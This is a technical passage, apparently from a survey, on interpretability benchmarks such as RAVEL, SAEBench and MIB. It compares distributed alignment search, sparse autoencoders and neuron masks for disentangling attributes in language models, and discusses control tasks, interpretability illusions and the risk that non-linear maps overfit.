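But the five methods are less independent than they look, because they all search for a linear subspace. Even a set of neurons is a subspace, with directions along the original axes. MDAS can in principle choose any subspace that the others can, and only MDAS and MDBM have a loss that penalizes changes to other attributes. So once MDAS has failed, the other failures add little evidence, except some reassurance that MDAS didn't fail only because its training got stuck at a poor solution.

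A linear search can fail to separate two attributes even when a model stores them separately. Suppose a model represents each city as a vector of two numbers, with the country stored as the angle and the language as the length. Paris is at (1, 0), with an angle of 0° and a length of 1. Tokyo is at (0, 2), with an angle of 90° and a length of 2. Changing only Paris's country to Tokyo's should give (0, 1). Replacing Paris's first number with Tokyo's gives (0, 0), and replacing the second gives (1, 2). Rotating the axes first doesn't help, because swapping along any one direction gives a point on the circle whose diameter is the line from Paris to Tokyo, and (0, 1) is inside that circle. Swapping the angle gives exactly (0, 1). All five methods would find the two attributes entangled in this model. The comparison gives no evidence that Llama 2 stores countries as angles, but these methods couldn't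 have detected it if it did.

Another assumption is that the experimenters looked in the right place, which may not be true for the birth years of Nobel laureates. Llama 2 answers nearly all of the filtered laureate prompts correctly, so it presumably encodes most of the birth years. Yet on unseen laureates, no method changes the birth year to the source's in more than 2.3% of tests. PCA gets 2.3% even though its swap alters the other attributes about 70% of the time. The model still has a usable representation of birth years, but it may be at another token of the name, or only become available in a later layer.

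Huang and colleagues list this among their limitations, since attributes can be spread over several tokens or layers. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, call the focus on the last token a heuristic that doesn't hold for every entity. They train a second network to choose which tokens to swap in the two prompts. Their method no longer relies on the last token, but it still assumes linearity because it swaps a linear subspace within a single layer.

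The choice of token alone is a weaker explanation for why country and language change together. If some of the information about the language were at another token, a swap at the last token should change the language less often, which would make the country feature look better separated from language. A better version of the country feature could still exist elsewhere.

The methods also share their training data, and a city's country is a good predictor of its language. This correlation is a serious problem for the adversarial probe but matters less for MDAS, whose loss penalizes features that mix the two attributes even when they are correlated. Correlation also doesn't easily explain the results for latitude and longitude, which are more likely due to their shared number format.

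Finally, the tests measure the model's answers, but the claim is about how the model stores the attributes. As with country and continent, a later layer could compute the language from the country even if the model stored the two separately. Changing the country would then change the language, but the reverse should not happen. Huang and colleagues found effects in both directions with DAS, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the DAS loss doesn't discourage a language feature from also including the country.

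The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that Huang and colleagues' methods found no linear subspace, at the locations they tested in Llama 2 7B, that cleanly changed the country without the language. The positive result for language and continent is easier to interpret, because a single feature that changes one and preserves the other is enough to show that a swap can separate them. Huang and colleagues also warn that different methods may work better on other models, and recommend rerunning RAVEL on any new model before choosing a method. Mueller and colleagues did this for country, continent and language on newer models, and generally found evidence that the three can be localized and disentangled. The difficulty of separating country from language may therefore be particular to Llama 2, or to the way this first experiment searched for them.

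## Later comparisons of sparse autoencoders and learned subspaces

On Llama 2 7B, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored about the same as an unedited model, possibly because Huang and colleagues had trained it on relatively little text and chosen its units with a probe. Later studies used SAEs trained on much more text and chose the units with a mask trained on the swaps. They also used other language models, and most of the studies changed the test.

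### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger published the first of these studies in 2024. They tested whether four published SAEs for GPT-2 small could separate a city's country from its continent, with a mask over neurons as the baseline and DAS as the skyline. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent for the two layers they report in detail.

| Coordinates | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
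|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve outputs | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve outputs and later activations | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only the OpenAI SAE can match the neurons, but matching them is probably not an achievement. In layer 1, the OpenAI SAE's country mask gives the wanted answer on 95% of country questions and 51% of continent questions. Its continent mask, which should do the opposite job, gives the wanted answer on 97% and 49%. If about half of the test pairs share a continent, as the neuron results suggested, swapping everything would produce the country mask's scores, and swapping nothing would produce the continent mask's scores.

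The Bloom SAE scores below this floor, and most of the shortfall seems to come from damage done by its reconstruction. Reconstruction alone does more harm in layer 1 than in layer 5, and the Disentangle score is also lower in layer 1. The Apollo results are harder to explain. In layer 1, passing the vectors through the second Apollo SAE without a swap reportedly removes all the model's knowledge of the cities in the continent data. Yet after a continent swap through the same SAE, the model still gives the right country in 82% of tests. Both figures can't describe the same set-up, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from them.

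DAS is the only method in the table that clearly separates the two attributes, scoring above 90% on both questions for both features. Its score stays at about 95% through the first seven layers and then declines, because the model has begun to move the information away from the city's name.

It is uncertain how much this shows, because the training and test pairs use the same forty cities. Vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, so forty of them are almost certainly linearly independent. If they are, then for any labelling of the cities, even an arbitrary one, projecting the vectors onto some direction gives the labels exactly. The DAS result isn't trivial, because the model must also respond to a swap along that direction. But the subspace could still be overfitted to these forty cities, and the test would not reveal it.

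In Llama 2, country features from the early layers failed on new cities, and a score of 94 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small could come from features that would fail in the same way. The SAEs failed even on the lenient split, so its leniency doesn't weaken the case against them. The DAS figure probably overstates the skyline for new cities by an unknown amount.

### More than 200 autoencoders on one test

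*SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs mainly with one another. Its RAVEL test covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). The test keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. The 3,000 test examples don't overlap with the 7,000 used to train the mask, but the paper doesn't say that they involve new entities.

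This version leaves out latitude, longitude, timezone, and the laureates' years of birth and award. Several of these were among the hardest attributes in Llama 2. The easier selection probably explains much of why the skyline, a combination of MDAS and MDBM, reaches 0.87, compared with 0.60 for MDAS on new entities in the first comparison.

The SAEs come in seven designs and three sizes, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 units. The average number of units active at once, called L0, ranges from 20 to 1,000. Most results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024. All the SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them should come from the design.

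The Matryoshka SAE gets the best RAVEL scores in the usual range of 40 to 200 active units, although it reconstructs the vectors slightly worse than some other designs. Above 200 active units, its lead often disappears. It trains nested groups of units, each of which has to reconstruct the vector without the units outside the group, so the smallest group has to cover general concepts. The original ReLU design gets the worst RAVEL scores.

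Feature absorption may explain why the design matters for attributes like these. Suppose an SAE has one unit for India and another for Asia. Every Indian city would activate both, even though the India unit already implies Asia. The SAE can use one fewer active unit if the India unit also encodes the continent and the other unit comes to represent "Asia, except India". But the SAE then no longer separates country from continent for Indian cities, as RAVEL requires. Swapping the Asia unit doesn't change Mumbai's continent, and swapping the India unit changes both its country and its continent. Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption in the suite's separate test for it and also do better on RAVEL, which fits this explanation, though *SAEBench* does not test the link directly.

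RAVEL scores also rise with the number of active units, and the best ones come at an L0 above 400, well outside the range researchers normally use. The paper hypothesizes that an SAE with few active units has to pack several concepts into each. Another possible explanation is that the RAVEL test leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE with more active units usually has a smaller error, so it changes fewer of the answers that should stay the same. Reconstruction can't fully explain the scores, because the Matryoshka SAEs score highest with slightly worse reconstructions. Running the test with the error added back would show how much of the trend remains.

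The paper reports that most designs get worse at separating concepts as they grow larger, while Matryoshka SAEs improve. Its examples are absorption, where even Matryoshka SAEs get slightly worse, and a test in which researchers remove a misleading signal, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. RAVEL may not follow the same pattern, because the mask can select as many units as necessary. A concept that a larger SAE splits over ten units is therefore less of a problem than in a test that allows only a fixed number of units.

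The same flexibility is a weakness when the goal is to check whether a method has found all of a concept. *SAEBench* points out that changing a few important units can alter the model's answer even if many other units also represent the concept. A successful swap shows that the selected units are sufficient to change the answer, but some of the old value may remain in the vector. The suite therefore includes two further tests that set the selected units to zero and check whether a classifier can still detect the concept.

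RAVEL has since become a routine check for new SAEs. *AbsTopK*, which lets units take negative as well as positive values, and *C²R* both use it alongside other measures. Higher scores in such papers should be interpreted with care, because a new design can score higher simply by having more active units. *SAEBench* recommends training several SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, along with directly comparable baselines, and comparing the full curves of score against L0.

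### Attributes as variables in a causal model

*SAEBench* mostly ranks SAEs, while MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares them with other featurizers. One of MIB's two tracks covers circuits, the sets of components and connections that produce a behaviour. The other covers causal variables and includes a version of RAVEL.

In the second track, the experimenter writes down a small algorithm, with named intermediate variables, that the language model might be following. For RAVEL, the algorithm takes the city and the question, looks up the city's country, continent and language, and outputs whichever one the question is about. A method must find features for each of the three attributes. The score is the share of swaps after which the language model and the algorithm give the same answer.

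For questions about cities, this scoring amounts to the Cause and Iso tests, but it also works for other tasks. In multiple-choice questions, for example, the algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then its letter. If the source question's answer is the third option, swapping in that position should make the model choose the base question's third option, whatever its letter.

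Mueller and colleagues ran the RAVEL task on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024. Before filtering, Gemma answered 70.5% of the prompts correctly and Llama answered 66.5%. The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The table gives the average score over all layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
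|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over SAE units | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Mask over principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Whole-vector replacement | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

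DAS has the highest score in every column, on average and at the best layer. Its average score is 4 to 9 points higher than that of the neurons. The SAE units average lower than the neurons in all six columns. At the best layer, they lead the neurons by one point for continent and language in Gemma and trail them everywhere else, by as much as 9 points.

These differences are small for a test set of 1,000 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error at a single layer would be about 1.6 points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. The SAE units trail in every column, which is stronger evidence, but the columns for one model probably share many cities, so they aren't six independent experiments. The data support the claim that SAE units are no better than neurons more firmly than the claim that they are worse.

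Muratore and Mathis also swapped a random subspace in Gemma for comparison. Averaged over layers, the mask over SAE units scores three points higher than the random subspace for continent and one or two points lower for the other attributes. At its best layer, the SAE still carries some usable information, scoring 72% for continent and 56% for country.

On RAVEL, masks over SAE units have a higher average than masks over principal components in all six columns of Mueller and colleagues' table, although the paper says that SAE masks do worst "across the board" apart from whole-vector replacement. For country in Gemma, masks over principal components average 47%, slightly below the 49% for whole-vector replacement. If the featurizer kept all the components, a mask that selected every one of them would reproduce whole-vector replacement exactly, so the training can't always have found the best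 mask. It may also have missed the best masks over SAE units.

The choice of source prompts also affects the scores. For the country feature in Gemma, DAS does well in layers 18 and 19 when the source prompt is about another attribute. When the source prompt is a Wikipedia sentence, its scores are generally lower, and the useful signal appears in the middle layers, at the last token of the city's name. The average over both kinds of prompt therefore hides the weaker result on Wikipedia sentences.

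An experiment on addition shows that the wrong source prompts can be badly misleading. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried 1 in Llama, using source sums that changed the carry but kept the rest of the calculation as similar as possible. DAS seemed to find it in the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt. But changing the carry in those sums always changed the tens digit of the answer too, so a feature for that digit would have passed the same test. The feature DAS found failed completely with random source sums.

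Outside RAVEL, DAS usually leads by more. For the position of the right option in simple multiple-choice questions, DAS scores 93% in Gemma and 91% in Llama at its best layer, compared with 65% in both models for SAE units, and 84% and 73% for neurons. The main exception is the carry in Gemma, where the mask over neurons scores 43% and DAS scores 35% at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma results for this variable to be at chance, so Gemma may have no representation of the carry for these methods to find.

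They conclude that their results challenge the usefulness of SAEs as featurizers for known variables, and note that this agrees with AxBench, a steering benchmark. The conclusion holds for the SAEs they tested, which came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Neither uses the Matryoshka design, and *SAEBench* found large differences between designs on the same Gemma model, so a Matryoshka SAE might still beat a mask over neurons. Combining their results with those from *SAEBench* doesn't settle the question because the two benchmarks use different protocols.

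### Learning more than a linear subspace

Mueller and colleagues also set up a public leaderboard for new methods. Entrants may use any invertible featurizer, not just a rotation.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition that used this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, but only one team entered the causal variable track, with two methods. According to the organizers, the two causal variable methods achieved significant gains by replacing the baselines' featurizers with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. The non-linear parts included activation functions and small multilayer perceptrons.

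This is the first sign in these comparisons that other methods can do better than linear subspaces. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from a single team and the claim concerns a track with several tasks, not RAVEL alone. A more flexible featurizer can also produce the right outputs without matching anything in the model, which makes its gains harder to interpret.

*HyperDAS* lets the choice of token vary. Sun and colleagues train a second network that takes a description of the attribute, picks the tokens and constructs the subspace for the swap, so one network can serve many attributes. They report state-of-the-art results on RAVEL with Llama 3 8B.

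If the network beats MDAS, it may have found a better token, a better subspace at the same token, or both, and these are easy to confuse in a single score. Only a better token would show that the last token of the name was the wrong one to use. An experimenter could separate the two improvements by giving MDAS the tokens the network chose, or by forcing the network to use the last token.

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis kept the linear subspace but trained it on the model's own probabilities. Their method beat DAS on the science questions but not on RAVEL, so DAS's lead on RAVEL may depend partly on the clean labels that the benchmark provides for every city.

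### Finding the inputs on which a feature fails

A score of 70% could mean that a feature works 70% of the time for every kind of input, or that it works perfectly for some kinds and hardly at all for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a procedure for telling these cases apart. The procedure keeps only the inputs that the model gets right, finds a candidate feature (for example with DAS), and swaps that feature between pairs of inputs in both directions. If both swaps give the predicted answer, it connects the two inputs in a graph.

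If every pair of inputs in a group is connected, the hypothesis holds without exception in that group. A few stray failures would break up such a group, so in practice the authors look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, because anyone can get a high score by picking out the successful cases after the fact. If the classifier can't recognize the group among new inputs, the group may be an accident of the sample.

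Their main illustration is a logic task. They trained GPT-2 small to decide whether

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

is true, where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are simple comparisons between tokens, each true half the time. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. DAS then found a feature for the answer o₅ in layer 7, at a token before the end of the prompt, with a score of about 0.78. That is too high for chance and too low for a correct explanation.

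The difference between the two groups explains this result. In one group, "o₁ and o₂" was false for nearly every input, and in the other it was true. When it is false, the answer is o₃, so a feature that carries only o₃ looks like a feature for the whole answer.

A calculation that assumes the feature carries only o₃ supports this diagnosis. "o₁ and o₂" is true for a quarter of the inputs, so two random inputs agree on it with probability (¾)² + (¼)² = 0.625. When they agree, swapping o₃ always gives the predicted answer. When they disagree, swapping o₃ gives the predicted answer only if the source's o₃ is true, which happens half of the time. The expected score is 0.625 + 0.375 × ½ ≈ 0.81, close to the measured 0.78.

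The authors then added "o₁ and o₂" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, and DAS found a nearly perfect feature for it at a later token. They repeated the procedure on a weaker signal for the new variable and identified o₁ as a further step. They thus used an imperfect score to improve their hypothesis, whereas a normal benchmark would only have recorded a failure.

They also apply the procedure to RAVEL, where it could in the same way show failures that an average over all cities would hide. For example, a language feature might work between cities in countries with one dominant language but fail for cities like Brussels.

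But attributes with few values can mislead here too. All the European cities would form a perfect group even under a continent feature that has no effect, because the right answer never changes. The logic task has a mild form of this problem. Whenever "o₁ and o₂" is true, the answer is also true, so the high score within that group is not evidence for the feature. The other group is more informative because the answer varies within it. Reports of successful groups on RAVEL should therefore include the number of different values in each group.

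### Which results carry over

The studies agree more on rankings than on scores. The table separates results that hold across several models from comparisons that are invalid because the protocol changed.

| Comparison | Results so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace and mask over neurons | The subspace scores higher on RAVEL in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. | Repeated across four models |
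| SAE units and neurons, both chosen by a mask | The SAE units have no general advantage in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. | Repeated across three models, but without Matryoshka SAEs |
| Matryoshka and other SAEs | Matryoshka SAEs lead on RAVEL in Gemma 2 2B with 40 to 200 active units. | One study |
| Non-linear and linear featurizers | One team reports gains on the causal variable track. | Not yet repeated |
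| DAS in Chaudhary and Geiger and in Mueller and colleagues | 94 to 96% in single layers; 57 to 75% averaged over layers | Not comparable: the first study has two attributes and tests on its training cities |
| Skyline in *SAEBench* and MDAS on Llama 2 7B | 0.87; 0.60 on new entities | Not comparable: different models, methods and attributes |
| SAEs in *SAEBench* and in Mueller and colleagues | Both use Gemma 2 2B. | Not comparable: only the second adds the reconstruction error back, and the entities and layers differ |

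## Checking whether a score reflects the model or the method's training

In four language models, the subspaces that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns have scored higher on RAVEL than sets of neurons. DAS trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores, so a high score could mean either that DAS has found where the model stores an attribute or that the training has produced an edit that forces the model to give the right answer.

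Training can produce such edits. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that a fine-tuning method called ReFT trains interventions built on DAS to change a model's behavior. They also quote a remark from CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, that DAS finds an effect even in a newly initialized model, whose weights are random. To tell whether a score reflects the model or the method's training, an experimenter has to change something that should matter and see whether the score changes.

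### Random labels

The same worry arose earlier about probes. A probe that predicts a word's part of speech from its vector can get a high score by memorizing a label for each word. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use them to study when a model learns concepts during training. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be an adverb. The random labels have the same frequencies as the real ones. They have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word. The probe's *selectivity* is

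selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

where both scores come from held-out data. If a probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points.

For RAVEL, the control task would assign each city a random continent. On the context split, where probes can memorize the test cities, they could probably learn random continents as well as real ones, so their selectivity would be close to zero. On the entity split, nothing about a new city predicts its random continent, so probes would do about as well on the control task as they would by guessing. Testing on new entities therefore already excludes most of the memorization that the control task is meant to detect, and selectivity adds a correction for guessing. With that correction, the probe's score of 0.75 on the texture of unseen objects would fall to 0.25 or less, while its 0.78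 on countries should fall much less.

Low selectivity means that the probe is powerful enough to get its score even if the model lacks the concept, so a low value doesn't show that the concept is missing. High selectivity shows that the concept is in the vector, but the model may not use it.

The subtraction works for other scores too. Wang and colleagues measure how much of the gradient of a model's training loss falls inside a probe's subspace, and compare this with the amount for a control probe. In the first 32 training steps of Pythia-1B, a small open model, the amount is larger for the real concept in only 59% of the measurements, little better than chance. From step 64 onward, it is larger in 90%.

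CausalGym applies the idea to interventions. Most of its 29 tasks concern grammar, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject. The score is a log odds ratio, which measures how far a swap moves the model from the base prompt's next word towards the source prompt's. For the control task, Arora and colleagues train the same methods with arbitrary labels and subtract the resulting score from the original.

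DAS loses most of its lead after this subtraction. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that the median ratio of its raw score to that of whole-vector replacement is between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on model size. For selectivity, the median ratio is between 0.52 and 1.70, and it exceeds 1 only in the two smallest of the nine models. Much of DAS's advantage over whole-vector replacement therefore comes from learning to produce whatever answer it is trained on. However, the control task gives one correction for a whole task and doesn't identify the layers and tokens where this happens.

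### A swap that opens a new path

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described how a subspace swap can change the output through a part of the vector that never carried the concept. Two coordinates are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose the base prompt's vector is (−1, 0) and the source prompt's vector is (1, 0). The first coordinate carries the concept, but the later layers use only the second.

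Next, we swap the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The base vector's component is −0.71 and the source vector's is 0.71, so the swap moves the base vector by 1.41 in this direction, which adds (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), so the second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, and the output changes.

| What the swap copies from the source | Edited vector | Change in the coordinate that the output reads |
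|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Part along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate *disconnected* and the second *dormant*. Swapping either one alone has no effect, but swapping along a direction that mixes them turns a difference in the disconnected coordinate into a change in the dormant one. DAS would find this direction easily, because its loss rewards any swap that produces the wanted answer.

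Replacing the whole vector exposes the problem, because copying everything from the source, including everything the feature supposedly carries, has no effect on the output. Testing on new entities would not expose it, because every city not used in training also has −1 or 1 in its first coordinate, so the swap works there too. RAVEL's Iso score would not help either. If the other attributes sit in a third and a fourth coordinate, the swap leaves them unchanged, and the feature could reach 100% on both Cause and Iso.

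Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a real model whose task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Replacing the activation along one direction in an MLP layer lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's entire output raised it by 8%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects need not be illusions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarize their argument in *Parasite Features* (2026). Many directions in a vector have no effect on later layers, and a model need not store a concept at right angles to all of them. A correct feature will often have a component along some of these directions, so finding one is no evidence against the feature.

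A small change to the example supports them. Suppose the model stores the concept in both coordinates, with (−1, −1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source, and the output still reads only the second. Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 now gives (1, 1), the source vector. The direction is the same as before, and its first component still doesn't affect the output, but the swap now copies a value that the source prompt produced. In the misleading case, the swap gives the second coordinate a value of 1, which neither prompt produces. We therefore can't tell from the direction alone whether a feature is genuine.

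### How far the whole vector moves the output

In the table, the two diagonal swaps have effects of +1 and −1, which add up to 0, the effect of swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first-order approximation, the effects of swapping a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector. The approximation is accurate for small changes. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

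Let Δ be the difference between the source and base vectors, and let w be the direction in which the output is most sensitive, with a length that gives the sensitivity. Swapping the part along a unit direction d has the effect

effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to d, and the second is how much the two prompts differ along it. In the example, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (2, 0), so the diagonal has an effect of 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The whole vector has the effect w · Δ, which is 0. The best single direction lies halfway between w and Δ. If the angle between them is θ, and less than 90 degrees, then

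largest effect / effect of the whole vector = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 60 degrees, the best direction moves the output 1.5 times as far as the whole vector does. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7 degrees just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3. By the formula, any method that looks for the largest effect can move the output much further than the whole vector does. Training DAS with its usual loss, cross-entropy, is roughly such a search, because the loss keeps falling as the wanted answer becomes more probable, even past its probability on the source prompt.

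To test this, they trained one-dimensional DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first intervened on the last vector before the output, where replacing the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the prompt, depending on the model. They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that is lowest when the intervention has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. The median deviation from that target was 3.0%. The model, the data and the form of the intervention were the same, so the excess must come from the cross-entropy loss.

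RAVEL swaps vectors at an earlier token, where the results are less clear-cut but support the same conclusion. In the six smallest models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-vector replacement at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and token. In one film review, for example, replacing the whole vector at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moves the model's verdict only 9% as far as replacing the entire review does, while using DAS there moves it 86% as far.

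Much of this extra effect comes from changes in attention. A learned direction can make later tokens attend more strongly to the edited token than they would in either natural run. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their unedited values, the effect of DAS at "cherished" fell from 86% to 9%. Across all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the extra effect but only about 10% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. A swap at "Paris" could produce an extra effect in the same way, since information in the city's vector reaches later tokens only through attention.

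Whole-vector replacement at one token can also be too weak a reference. If the model stores half of the information at another token, replacing either vector alone may have little effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also replaced a second part of the sentence and measured how much replacing the tested token's vector added to the effect. This hardly changed the result, and DAS still scored significantly higher than the reference at 15,998 locations.

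Their re-examination of CausalGym also found that the released code passes the token positions of the base and source prompts in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, simpler methods such as probes and differences of means rose to about the level of whole-vector replacement. Only DAS, the one method in the benchmark that trains for a larger effect, consistently stayed above that level, doing so on all 19 tasks in every model they reran.

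A rerun doesn't always confirm that a published score is above 100%, though. An earlier study reported that a DAS direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B had 109.8% of the effect of the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz got 114.7% with the same code, but the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% could be due to chance.

The comparison can also give the wrong answer. Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which has three coordinates, contains a misleading direction with the same effect as the whole vector. In the task with two names, they found a direction in the residual stream that lowered the model's preference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole vector, and judged it faithful after further tests. A larger effect than the whole vector's is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a direction to be misleading. The excess measures how much of the effect the information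 in the source vector can't explain.

### What this means for RAVEL and MIB

RAVEL and MIB mostly count right answers instead of measuring how far the output moves, so their scores can fail to show that a feature has a larger effect than replacing the whole vector. If whole-vector replacement already gives the right answer for every pair, a feature with three times the effect can't score higher.

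Where whole-vector replacement makes mistakes, accuracy does reflect part of DAS's excess effect. Just before the output, DAS had a larger effect than the whole vector in 1,103 cases and significantly higher accuracy in 555 of them. At earlier locations, accuracy was significantly higher in 8,800 of the 16,489 places where the effect was. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that two features with equal accuracy can differ in how much of their effect the model itself produces.

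They trained their own one-dimensional features, including some for RAVEL's cities, on pairs where the right answer after the swap is the model's answer to the source prompt. They did not recompute the published rankings of RAVEL or MIB. A fair comparison for RAVEL has to use the Cause score alone, because replacing the whole vector is bound to fail the Iso questions. If the language feature produces the source city's language more often than copying the city's whole vector does, the difference needs an explanation.

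At least one of RAVEL's published results shows no sign of an excess. For the country of birth of unseen Nobel laureates, MDAS changed the answer far less often than the PCA swap, which copies much of the vector. It is not known whether DAS's scores on cities include an excess, and this matters for the most consistent finding so far, DAS's lead over neurons. A mask over neurons also trains with cross-entropy, but only DAS can turn to a direction halfway between the one the source changes and the one that affects the output. Some of DAS's lead could therefore come from a larger excess instead of a better feature. The Iso terms in MDAS would not prevent this, because they penalize an edit only if it disturbs another attribute.

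Testing on new data does not remove the excess either. On held-out RAVEL prompts, DAS scored higher than the whole vector in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible. Held-out tests remove effects that are specific to the training entities, but a push that works for every entity still raises the score.

### Maps that can fit anything

The features so far were directions, reached by a rotation. MIB accepts any invertible featurizer, and more flexible ones make the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some limit on the featurizer, swaps can make any network appear to follow any algorithm for its task. More exactly, an invertible map always exists under which swapping a variable in the network has the same result as swapping it in the algorithm, for every pair of inputs. Their proof needs five assumptions:

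- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs never produce the same hidden vectors in any layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in their order.
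- The network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every prompt has its own vector, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the exact prompt from its vector. If every output is reachable, the map can send the edited coordinates to a vector that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network does little more than convert the prompt to a vector and the edited vector to an output.

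Such a map could exist without anyone being able to train it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried. Their main language task is again the one with two names, and the variable is the order in which the names appear. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. A non-linear map nevertheless reached high accuracy in all four. In models with random weights, it was perfect at every size. (The small trained models did somewhat worse than the random ones, perhaps because their vectors end up bunched in a few directions.)

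The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at about step 3,000 of training. A non-linear map with eight layers had almost perfect accuracy at every step tested, including step 0. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly along with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

They also tested a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or different in both. With linear maps, the variables were easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third, which would normally be evidence about where the network does the computation. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map reached over 80% even before the network was trained.

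The non-linear map failed when the names in the test sentences did not occur in the training sentences, apparently because it had learned how to handle particular names. Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that generalization should play a central part in such analyses. They caution that their maps did generalize to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary random split would have missed the problem. RAVEL's entity split is stricter because it tests on unseen entities, and MIB's private test set for the two-name task likewise uses names absent from its public data.

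Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an older debate. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if you can freely choose how to map physical states to computational ones, almost any object counts as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementing a computation relative to a permitted class of maps, and hold that the class should depend on what the explanation is for. They suggest judging the choice of class by generalization and prediction. On this view, a map that has to learn each name separately explains little, because it predicts nothing about new names.

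A simpler reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to believe the concept is linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. One option from that debate is to report scores for maps of increasing complexity, from neurons to rotations to small non-linear networks. If only the most complex map succeeds, much of the score probably comes from the map rather than the model. The non-linear entries that led to gains in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* would be good candidates for this comparison.

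### Linear maps that are not rotations

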